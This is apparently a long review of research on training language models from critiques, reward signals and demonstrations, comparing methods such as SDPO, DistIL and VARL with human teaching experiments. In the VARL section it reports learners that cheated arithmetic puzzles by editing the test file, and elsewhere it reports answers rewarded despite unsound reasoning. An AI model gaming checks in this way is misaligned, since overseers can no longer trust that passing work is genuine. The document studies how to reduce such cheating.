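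They also compared the sources of feedback. After 60 training steps, the learner solved 39.9% of problems when the teacher saw only the program's output, 42.6% when it saw only the learner's own correct solutions, and 48.3% when it saw both. Much of SDPO's success therefore depended on having tests that could identify correct solutions. Including the learner's failed attempt in the teacher's instructions didn't help, because the teacher then tended to repeat the same approach.

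### How a better teacher can make the learner worse

SDPO pulls the learner towards a teacher that is better on average. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show that this can backfire. Their example has three possible answers, and the teacher gets a higher average reward than the learner because it gives the excellent answer more often. The table also shows the effect of one small training step (step size 0.1) under SDPO's basic formula and under their own method, DistIL.

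| Answer | Reward | Learner | Teacher | Learner after an SDPO step | Learner after a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

SDPO's formula depends on the logarithm of how much more often the learner gives an answer than the teacher does. With a step size of η, an answer's new probability is

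π_new(y) = π(y) × [1 − η × (log(π(y)/π_T(y)) − m)],

where π_T is the teacher's policy and m is the learner's average value of the logarithm, here 0.77. The learner gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher, and log 9 is about 2.2, so that answer loses 14% of its probability. The other two answers share what it loses. The excellent answer grows by 26% of a very small number. The bad answer grows by only 10%, but it started out ten times as likely, so it takes most of the freed probability. The learner now gives the worst answer more often and earns less, even though its teacher is better than it is.

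The example is artificial and concerns an idealised step. In their experiments, Hübotter and colleagues also used a gentler measure of the gap between learner and teacher, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the wider family of measures that includes it does not guarantee improvement in general. By their formula, a Jensen-Shannon step would also lower the average reward in this example, but less than a tenth as fast.

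They also object to how SDPO assigns credit. It scores each word by how much the learner and the teacher disagree at that word, and ignores any disagreement the word leads to later. Suppose the first line of a proof commits the learner to a hopeless approach. That line may look reasonable even to a teacher that has seen the critique, while the problem appears ten lines later. Word-by-word credit then corrects the later lines but not the first.

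Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that first chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, each a third of the time, and then makes a further choice. Only *b* earns a reward. The teacher agrees with the learner about the first choice and disagrees only about what to do after *a*. SDPO therefore leaves the first choice unchanged, and the average reward stays at 1/3. If the learner also counts the later disagreement against *a*, it ends up choosing *a* a fifth of the time and *b* two fifths of the time, which raises the average reward to 2/5.

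DistIL changes both parts of the method. It raises the probability of each possible next word in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it, which in the three-answer example moves the learner a tenth of the way towards the teacher. It also penalizes each word by the average disagreement between learner and teacher over the rest of the answer. As in DAgger, the learner acts and the teacher responds to the situations it reaches, but here the teacher is the learner itself, given feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, a step of size η changes the average reward by η × Δ, where Δ is the teacher's advantage over the learner, so the reward falls if the feedback makes the teacher worse than the learner.

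In practice DistIL's advantage over SDPO was modest. On university-level questions in four sciences, after five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better version of reward-only training. For Olmo3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7%, although SDPO did better in materials science and reward-only training was slightly ahead in biology. On programming problems, the three methods solved 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. SDPO's flaws seem to have lowered its scores by a few points in these tests without preventing learning. SDPO was less steady, though. When the model had 16 tries at each biology question, the score for its best try fell sharply after about 100 training steps.

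In the science tests, the teacher saw correct answers that the learner had produced, and in the programming tests it saw records of the code running, but it saw no written critiques in either. A third experiment showed the teacher a full solution to each of 738 very hard mathematics problems. DistIL raised the smaller of two learners from 50.3% to 55.3% on AIME25, the following year's competition, while reward-only training achieved nothing because the learner never got a training problem right. However, a full solution is a demonstration, so this result does not apply to an overseer who can only comment.

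### When a critique does not help

All these methods work only if the learner does better with the feedback than without it. Agrawal and colleagues make this their central assumption, and write that there would otherwise be no reason to expect distilling the teacher to help. Their three-answer example shows that this condition is not always enough.

The learner doesn't need to be able to use critiques from the start. On the Shortest Path task, the untrained model solved 3.4% of grids with or without a critique, yet this was one of the tasks where critiques eventually helped most. Song and colleagues also reward the answers that follow a critique, so the model can learn to use critiques during training. With rewards on both rounds and no self-distillation, it scored 83.6% after a critique but only 38.4% on its first answers. Self-distillation could then help the model apply what it had learned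 to its first answers.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine programming problems so hard that 64 attempts by the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of including a solution. They trained on each problem separately and allowed about 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for simply trying again and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in one long conversation. At the start, the teacher solved almost none of the hard problems in this part of the study, and its success rate was zero on 78% of them. Its objections to individual words still helped the learner improve. Like an overseer who can criticise but not demonstrate, a teacher that cannot yet write a correct program may be able to recognise a faulty line.

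A model's ability limits how much it can learn from written feedback. SDPO did much better than reward-only training with Qwen3-8B, only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to small models being less able to use text in their input. They also warn that SDPO may fail if the feedback is uninformative or misleading.

Someone or something also has to judge whether the new answer is better. In self-distillation, a score gives the learner some protection, because if a misleading critique leads to a mistake, training makes that answer less likely. SDPO lacks this protection when it works from the feedback alone, so a teacher that has seen a false objection may assign a lower probability to the correct words. A learner trained to predict critiques will reproduce the critic's errors as well as the insights.

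An overseer without an automatic checker would have to score the new answers as well as criticise the old ones, and the two judgements would probably share mistakes. Someone who objects to a correct step in a proof is likely to approve a new answer that removes it, and training would then teach the model to make the same error.

A checker that tests only final answers can reward bad reasoning. In one Knights and Knaves example from Song and colleagues, the learner gets a puzzle wrong, receives a critique and writes a new solution in fourteen steps. The steps discuss truth tables and contradictions but never work out who is lying, yet the solution ends with the correct answer. With five people there are only 32 possible answers, so some guesses will be right. Training rewards this solution as if it were a sound deduction, though an overseer who read the steps could have objected.

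### Who wrote the critiques?

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner. Its instructions, printed in the appendix, contained the problem and the learner's solution but no reference answer, so it had to find the mistakes itself. But a model of that size could very probably have solved most of the problems too. Like most experiments on comments, these did not test a critic that could comment on the task but not demonstrate it.

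Some of its critiques also went beyond commenting. The instructions called for "concrete, actionable hints". In a Shortest Path example, the critic lists every cell on a route from the start to the destination, so the learner only has to translate the list into "right, down, down, down". In a mathematics example, the learner has added two numbers wrongly, and the critic supplies the correct total, which is the final answer to the problem. By the dividing test, the list of cells amounts to a demonstration and the total is a correction. The critique in the Knights and Knaves example is closer to a pure comment. The critic objects that the learner trusted one islander merely because he had vouched for another, and suggests some ways to continue. To find out how much comments alone contribute, researchers would have to remove every critique that gives away part of the answer and train again.

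*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the critic. Its method asks for a critique only when all eight attempts at a problem have failed. The learner then makes eight more attempts using the critique, and if these also fail, it gets another critique and a last round. It learns from the new attempts only if a checker finds a correct answer among them. If all eight are correct, the group contains no failures for comparison, so the method uses the preceding eight failures instead.

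MulFeRL keeps the critique during training, unlike self-distillation, and places it in a marked slot within the learner's reasoning. When nobody supplies a critique, the learner can fill the slot with its own remarks or leave it empty. The critics were told to identify errors and suggest fixes without revealing the answer.

The learner in the main comparison was Qwen3-4B, which averaged 50.3% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning before training and 61.2% after training on rewards alone. The table shows its average after training with each of four critics.

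| Critic | SDPO | Predicting critiques | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker than the learner | 57.9 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| A frozen copy of the learner | 60.1 | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 68.4 |

With the weakest critic, learners trained with SDPO or critique prediction scored about 3 points lower than with no critic. Averages varied by only about 0.6 points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Critique-GRPO led to a similar drop. MulFeRL, which learns only from progress that a checker has confirmed, did no better with this critic than rewards alone. The confirmation apparently prevented the bad critiques from doing harm but could not make them useful.

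When a copy of the learner wrote the comments, MulFeRL scored more than 4 points higher than reward-only training, even though the copy was no better at mathematics than the learner had been. But the copy had information the learner lacked when answering, because the checker had already established that all eight attempts were wrong. MulFeRL also gives the learner up to 16 extra attempts at each hard problem. The gain therefore need not come from expertise in the comments, and an overseer without a checker might not be able to reproduce it.

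These results also show that the large improvements on puzzles do not automatically carry over to broader training in mathematics. Even with GPT-4o as the critic, SDPO and critique prediction beat rewards alone by less than 2 points. With Qwen2.5-7B as the learner, they averaged 38.8% and 39.1%, below the 39.6% for rewards alone, while MulFeRL reached 46.3%. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, however, and may not have found the best settings for them.

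Of the four papers, only *MulFeRL* tests a critic weaker than the learner, and none uses human critics. *MulFeRL*'s critic, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is a poor stand-in for an overseer who can only comment, because it is probably bad at finding mistakes as well as at solving problems. A fairer experiment would recruit critics who fail the task themselves, then measure how often each one finds a real error and how much a learner improves with that critic's comments.

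## What happens when feedback and demonstrations are tried on the same task?

Researchers have trained copies of the same model on the same task, some with demonstrations and some with judgements of their own attempts. Demonstrations work much better in some of these comparisons and worse in others. The result depends largely on how good the demonstrations are, how often the model succeeds before training and how much practice it gets.

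### Six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback, more than most studies do: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. Of their ten environments, six were simulated bodies learning to move, including Hopper, three were driving tasks, and one was a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole. For each environment, they generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback and trained a reward model on each kind. They then used reinforcement learning to train a learner on the rewards each model predicted.

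The reward model learned to score each demonstration above a clip of random movement. The learner did not copy the demonstrations and had to find its own way to a high score.

Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a jointed body propels itself through a fluid. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced learners as good as the experts. In Swimmer and Ant, the learners did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

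Descriptions probably did so well partly because of how Metz and colleagues made them. The researchers sorted moments, each made up of a situation and an action, into 10,000 groups and labelled each group with its average true reward. A person would have to make 10,000 statements like "moments when the leg is bent this far and pushes this hard are worth 0.7". The researchers acknowledge that such descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

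The researchers also added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Those trained on demonstrations matched the true reward less closely before errors were added, but the errors affected them less. Moderate errors sometimes improved the learner's performance, especially with corrections, perhaps because they kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips. When the researchers reduced the number of items, ratings and descriptions became noticeably less useful, while comparisons were affected relatively little.

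An accurate reward model did not guarantee a good learner. In the Ant environment, the predicted rewards followed the true ones closely, yet the learner did poorly. In Humanoid, the predictions were less accurate, particularly with demonstrations, but the learner came close to the expert. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, but no better than the average kind in Walker2d.

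The study simulated all of its feedback. The researchers calculated the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and took the demonstrations and corrections from expert policies trained on that reward. The simulated errors were random and mostly reversed comparisons between clips of similar value, which are the kind of errors a well-informed judge would make. None of the simulated commentators misunderstood the task, so the results apply to experts choosing between kinds of feedback, not to overseers who can only comment.

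### Perfect examples against a short period of practice

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested a language model on working out why an AI system's training had gone wrong. Each problem contained a faulty configuration, performance summaries and log extracts, some of which included a striking line unrelated to the fault. The model had to name the fault, calculate quantities such as how many examples the system processed at each step, and supply corrected settings. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

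The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. One copy trained on demonstrations, which were 1,200 problems with their correct answers. Another trained by reinforcement learning for 60 steps, in which it attempted the training problems and received only scores. A third trained on the demonstrations and then on scores.

| Training | Average score on hard problems | Average score on unfamiliar versions |
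|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Scores only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then scores | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the hard problems, demonstrations closed three quarters of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Adding scores after the demonstrations made almost no difference. Sagtani and Garg measured this last effect on types of problem they had chosen in advance. On the hard versions, the gain was 0.22 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so the true effect may be zero. On the unfamiliar versions, it was 0.33 points, just large enough to distinguish from zero.

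Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the model tended to repeat the mistakes that remained after the demonstrations, so it could learn little from scores. They used GRPO, which learns only from differences in score within a group of answers, here eight to the same problem. If all eight contain the same mistake and score 0.75, the model learns nothing from them. After the demonstrations, there were 160 hard problems the model had not fully mastered, and on 95 of them its three test answers all received the same score. If they are right, scores should add more where a model's remaining mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

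This does not explain why the copy trained only on scores learned so little. It may have rarely produced good answers to reinforce, or it may have needed more practice. Its 60 steps of 16 problems each covered 960 problems, fewer than the training set contains, and Sagtani and Garg kept the changes at each step small. They also used only one small model, one algorithm and one random seed. The whole study cost $8.69 in computing, so a longer run would be affordable.

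The demonstrations were also perfect, because the same program generated the problems and the answers. Sagtani and Garg point out that this favours demonstrations. An overseer who could only comment would have none of those 1,200 answers, and could at best get the results in the second row of the table.

### When comments lead to better work than the examples

A learner that copies mediocre demonstrations will probably be mediocre too, but comments can improve it beyond that level. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and used it to train the summarising model further by reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones and to those of much larger models trained only on demonstrations. *Learning to summarize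 with human feedback* reports that a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way could also summarise news articles, although all its human feedback concerned Reddit posts. People rated its news summaries above the human-written ones when length was taken into account.

The human summaries were not a high standard. A reviewer on NeurIPS's page for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) described such references as "usually noisy". The judges could presumably have written decent summaries themselves. The experiment therefore shows that comments can teach a learner to do better than the available examples, but not that they can teach it to do better than its judges could.

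The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero without demonstrations of how to reason through a problem. Instead, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, programs checked whether the model's answers were right and in the required format. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, according to Nature Asia.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in a second model, R1. The company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a selection of the model's own best answers, mixed with other material, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same benchmark, only about two points higher than R1-Zero, so the examples seem to have improved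 readability more than mathematical ability.

R1-Zero started from a much larger model than Sagtani and Garg's, and that model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning in ordinary text. Right-or-wrong feedback could build on whatever good reasoning the model already produced some of the time.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared training on a large model's answers with training on a smaller model's rewards. One copy of a model learned to reproduce answers written by GPT-OSS-120B. Another copy wrote its own answers and received rewards from GPT-OSS-20B, which is one sixth the size. The second copy did better on every test. On the MATH500 problems, copying lowered the model's score from 87.6% to 83.6%, while rewards raised it to 89.6%. On the harder AIME24, copying lowered the score from 35.7% to 31.8%, while rewards raised it to 39.3%. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations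 overwrote skills the model already had.

So a weaker judge can teach more than a stronger demonstrator. But GPT-OSS-20B is a capable model and could probably have done many of the tasks it judged.

### Giving both learners the same amount of practice

Chu and colleagues summed up results of this kind in the title of their 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations, and RL is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that in their experiments with an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, models trained on demonstrations struggled when the test differed from what they had practised, while models trained on rewards coped better. *Reasoning Before Translation* itself reports that rewards consistently worked better than demonstrations for legal translation.

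Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suspected that the comparison was unfair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. Training with right-or-wrong rewards raised its average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, worked equally well for mathematics but less well for the other tasks.

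However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When the researchers increased the number of correct solutions to 39,000, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, most of the gap closed. They then added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, and the gap disappeared. The wrong solutions may have helped because many of their steps were correct.

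Hou and colleagues think the larger collections helped by including rarer ways of solving problems. They had another model label the methods, and it identified 138. Larger collections contained more of the rare methods, which also proved useful outside mathematics.

Solutions written by the reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large collection took 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. A learner trained on that collection did better outside mathematics than the reward-trained model.

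This is less encouraging for human demonstrators than it sounds, because people wrote none of the solutions. Most of the solutions in the best collection came from a model that had already learned from verdicts. An overseer who could not solve the problems would first have to train such a model, which would require a checker. Producing that many demonstrations by other means can also cost too much. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the researchers abandoned one attempt to train on demonstrations partly because matching the scale of their reinforcement learning would have been exorbitantly expensive.

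It is also possible to turn demonstrations into rewards. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first train a model on demonstrations. They then give each new answer y to a question x the reward

r(x, y) = log [p_after(y | x) / p_before(y | x)],

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the answer before and after that training. If the demonstrations made an answer four times as likely, it earns log 4, or about 1.4. The model then practises on its own answers, including answers to questions for which nobody has written a demonstration. With Mistral-7B, the average score on four tests was 21.8 before training, 30.0 after the demonstrations and 32.4 after the extra practice. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the learner practising on its own attempts, even when demonstrations are the only human contribution.

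### When a judge is simpler to learn than a performer

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues investigated why learning a reward first should be useful. Suppose people have compared thousands of pairs of summaries. One method adjusts the policy directly, making the preferred summary in each pair more likely and the other less likely. A second method trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to score the policy's own attempts, as Christiano and colleagues did with Hopper.

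The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, both methods lead to the same policy. Yet when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only some.

They attribute this to the difference between judging and producing. Someone can judge a route through a maze knowing only that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but walking through the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A few comparisons between routes may be enough to teach a network the rule for judging, and the learner can then work out the turns through practice. A learner that trains directly on the comparisons has to learn every turn from them.

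Judging summaries seems to be simpler than writing them. When a model wrote several summaries and a reward model picked the best, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

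- They limited summaries to two words. Writing two words takes hardly any planning, so producing a good summary becomes about as simple as judging one. The reward model then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point at best.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. To judge by this standard, a model would have to know the human summary for every post, in which case it could simply write it out. The reward model gave no advantage at all.

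They also tested other explanations for the gap. For example, nearly tripling the number of posts the learner practised on barely improved its summaries, so the amount of practice does not seem to explain it.

Both methods started from a model already trained on demonstrations and then learned from comparisons, so the experiment tests how best to use comments and does not directly compare them with demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations, because a learner can also infer a way of judging from examples of good work. They expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, because the data would show what to do in every situation.

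The explanation also concerns what is simple for a neural network to learn, which is not always what is easy for a person to judge. A rule such as "every step must follow from the previous ones" is short, but the overseer may be unable to apply it to a long proof.

Sagtani and Garg's task resembles the ROUGE-L case because their program computes the right answer to score the learner's. The cases differ in that their learner received accurate scores and did not need to learn a reward model. But an overseer who has to work out the right answer before judging the learner's can usually demonstrate the task too.

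### Demonstrations first, comments afterwards

Developers often use both demonstrations and feedback. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large model that was trained first on demonstrations and then in a single stage of reinforcement learning. That stage covered programming, mathematics, search, office work and safety, among other things, and the model made 16 attempts at each task.

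In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, in more than 1,000 runs, on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixture often contained more comparisons than demonstrations, for instance three to one. On three of the four tasks, a set of 5,000 examples that was one quarter demonstrations did as well as a set of 20,000 that was three quarters demonstrations.

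Training without demonstrations worked badly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. Comparisons encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first raised mathematics scores by 15% to 20%. Demonstrations mattered less for following instructions, where the model mainly had to change its style.

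In these experiments, one demonstration counted the same as one comparison. But when GPT-4o produced the training data for mathematics, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, so the same money would have bought about twice as many comparisons.

The comparisons were between ready-made answers, not the learner's own attempts, so the preferred answer could show the learner something it would not have written itself, much as a demonstration does. An overseer who can compare only the learner's own attempts would probably need the initial demonstrations even more.

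Starting with demonstrations can also make later reinforcement learning less useful. *PriFT* (2026) compares several ways of training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. One of them, DFT, initially produced a better model than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but that model improved less during reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that DFT had narrowed the model's range of solutions, leaving fewer new ones to discover. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a first stage designed to keep the model's answers varied. After reinforcement learning, the model's average score was 58.7%, compared with 53.7% for the usual sequence. The method also did better than those that mix demonstrations and rewards in a single stage.

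Another option is to save demonstrations for the questions that need them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called ReLIFT, which is based on the observation that rewards work well for easy questions and demonstrations for hard ones. During reinforcement learning, ReLIFT picks out hard questions, collects expert solutions to them, and trains on the solutions once there are enough. This uses experts' time well, but it requires demonstrations for the questions an overseer is least likely to be able to answer.

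### A checker and human examples together

Demonstrations can also remain part of the reward throughout training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, developed a method called VARL for tasks where a checker measures only part of what people want. While the learner practises, a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its work from human examples. The learner's reward is

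R = c × D,

where c is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and D is the probability the discriminator gives to the answer being human. A correct answer that looks 60% likely to be human earns 0.6, one that looks 20% likely earns 0.2, and a wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks. If the learner starts to overuse some trick, the discriminator can learn to spot it, and the reward for using it falls.

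Damani and colleagues first tried this on 22,000 faulty programs with human-written repairs. A learner trained only on whether its programs passed the tests tended to rewrite them from scratch, despite instructions not to. One trained only on the human repairs made small changes that were rarely correct. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%, while keeping its changes close in size to the human ones.

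In story writing, the checker was another model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the learner's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training with the checker alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

The third task was a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the learner could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The examples came from an AI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. Learners trained first on the examples and then on the test results cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from what they had learned from the examples. With VARL, cheating increased briefly about 30 steps into training, then fell to around 1%, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The share of puzzles the learner solved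 without cheating rose from 20% to 60%.

In this method, the examples don't have to be the best possible work, because the checker tests for correctness. People who can write a tidy repair for an ordinary bug could help train a system to repair bugs they couldn't fix themselves. But the examples discourage a fault only if it is less common in them than in the learner's work. If human programmers often made the same mistake as the learner and the tests missed it, VARL would not discourage it.

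The method also needs a checker and a fair number of examples, and training can be unstable. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied too heavily on their length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

### Which conditions favour each source?

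Demonstrations are the better choice when someone can produce correct ones without too much time or money and the learner rarely succeeds on its own. They are especially useful when data or practice time is limited. A few may be enough if the learner mainly needs to pick up a format or an approach that it can then improve through practice.

Comments work better than demonstrations when the learner already succeeds some of the time, its attempts vary in quality, and the judge can reliably tell which are better. They help most when the available examples are mediocre, or when judging the task well is easier to learn than doing it well. If a checker measures only part of what people want, human examples can teach some of the rest.

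An overseer who can only comment therefore depends heavily on the starting model and on judging reliably. These experiments provide little evidence on whether such an overseer can judge reliably, because nearly all the judges were programs with access to the right answer, capable AI models, or people who could probably have done the task themselves.

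## When do human teachers do better by telling than by showing?

Psychologists have compared words with demonstrations by allowing some teachers only to write and others only to demonstrate the task. The teachers who write can say anything, so they sometimes correct the learner as well as comment. But much of what they write describes good work without supplying it, so these experiments are a useful test of how far words can replace a demonstration.

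### Objects with hidden values

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) paired people online as teacher and learner in a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes in four clusters, enough time to visit one cluster. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner saw only its shape and colour. Circles earned points, triangles earned nothing and squares lost points, while the colour determined how many. After each round, the learner saw the total score and the teacher could help. Some teachers typed messages, and others played the same round themselves while the learner watched.

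All the teachers saw the value and position of every object, and some also saw the shapes and colours. The study included 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. Everyone played ten rounds, and the highest possible total was 186.

| Teaching | Did the teacher see shapes and colours? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Yes | 100 |
| Messages | No | 59 |
| Demonstrations | Yes | 98 |
| Demonstrations | No | 105 |
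| None | – | 59 |
| None, but the player saw the values | – | 168 |

Messages worked about as well as demonstrations when the teacher and learner saw the same things. When the teacher could not see the shapes and colours, learners who received messages scored no higher than people without a teacher.

Teachers who saw what the learner saw could state rules, such as "pink is high positive". The others had to refer to particular objects, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1", which helped little in the next round because the objects had changed. Demonstrators avoided this problem because the learner could see which shapes and colours they chose, and most simply played as well as they could.

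Overseers of AI systems can easily end up like the teachers with the restricted view. Hopper's overseers watched video of the robot, while its policy received measurements such as joint angles. The overseers could tell a good flip from a bad one, but could not easily have explained the difference in terms of those measurements. In the game, teachers with a restricted view did better by demonstrating, which an overseer who can only comment cannot do.

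However, a machine can learn more from isolated verdicts than a person can. The game had only 12 combinations of shape and colour, and each round contained 20 objects. A program that recorded the value of every object could soon have worked out the rule, much as a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons without explanations. The poor results with restricted messages are therefore partly due to the limits of human learners, and partly to teachers who did not want to type out 20 numbers per round.

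### Rules that are hard to show

A demonstration does not show why the teacher acted. A teacher who picks up a pink circle may want pink things, circles or only pink circles. In the 2020 game, learners who watched demonstrations came to favour circles of every colour. Only those who received messages from a teacher with the full view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour.

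In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters more when the rule is complicated. The objects were now either good or bad, and differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. One of the simplest rules might be that all blue objects were good, and a harder one that solid pink objects and hollow blue ones were good. After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs said which of the eight possible objects were good. Both methods worked less well for harder rules, but the decline was steeper for demonstrations. Learners who had only watched tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, for example that triangles were good.

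A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. This made messages much less effective, but had no such effect on demonstrations. With the harder rules, teachers rated demonstrating as easy, but learners rated the demonstrations as hard to interpret. Both rated messages as easy if the teacher could see the features. The researchers caution that the balance may differ for physical skills, which people often teach by demonstration.

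These teachers and learners already shared a language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) looked for the same pattern in pairs of neural networks that had to invent one. The teacher network received a list of how much each colour and shape was worth, then sent the student either two demonstrations or ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. Each demonstration showed three objects and which one the teacher chose. The student then chose from three other objects. The symbols meant nothing at first but gradually acquired meanings as the two networks trained together.

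In the game with three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than symbols on lists of values that were not in the training data, but symbols worked better with four, five or six of each. The smallest game has only 36 lists, and the networks that used symbols seem to have fitted their code too closely to the lists they trained on. The largest game has 518,400 lists and 7,140 sets of three objects to demonstrate with. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful general statements, such as "red is good".

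### Teachers with little training

Yu and colleagues also varied the teacher's competence by training it on anywhere from 70% of the possible lists down to 5%. As the share fell, both groups of students did worse. Those who received demonstrations had a sharp drop at around 20%, and at 5% they chose no better than chance, while those who received symbols stayed well above it.

In one run at that lowest level, the teacher used only two messages for all its lists. Two messages cannot convey the value of every colour and shape, so each must have been a rough hint. One message from a better-trained teacher, for example, tended to mean that red, blue, squares and circles were worth more. The poorly trained demonstrator sent much more varied signals, but its student learned nothing useful from them.

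This is the closest these teaching experiments come to an overseer who cannot perform the task. The demonstrations were the teacher's own choices, and a poorly trained teacher presumably made more bad ones. But even the weakest teacher, like the weak experts in *RLIF*, had good information about what was valuable, because it received the true value of every colour and shape. It lacked only practice in using those values. An overseer who misunderstands the task would not have this information. The student was also as poorly trained as its teacher, so the experiment does not separate the effects of bad teaching from those of bad learning. The teacher sent its message before the student chose anything, so the results apply to descriptions given in advance, not to comments on an attempt.

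### Turning "good job" into numbers

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied comments on attempts in a similar collecting game, where 104 human teachers could write whatever they wanted to human learners. The teachers judged the attempt in 63% of rounds ("Not a good move") and described what was valuable in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad"). They named a better choice, which comes close to a correction, in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

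The researchers then built artificial learners that could use such messages. The simplest gave each message a score for how positive it sounded, from −30 to 30, and worked out which kinds of object it concerned. It then looked for values that would explain the scores:

score ≈ Σ (share of the message's objects that are of kind k) × (value of kind k).

Suppose the learner has collected three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17. The learner concludes that

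0.75 × value(pink square) + 0.25 × value(blue circle) ≈ 17.

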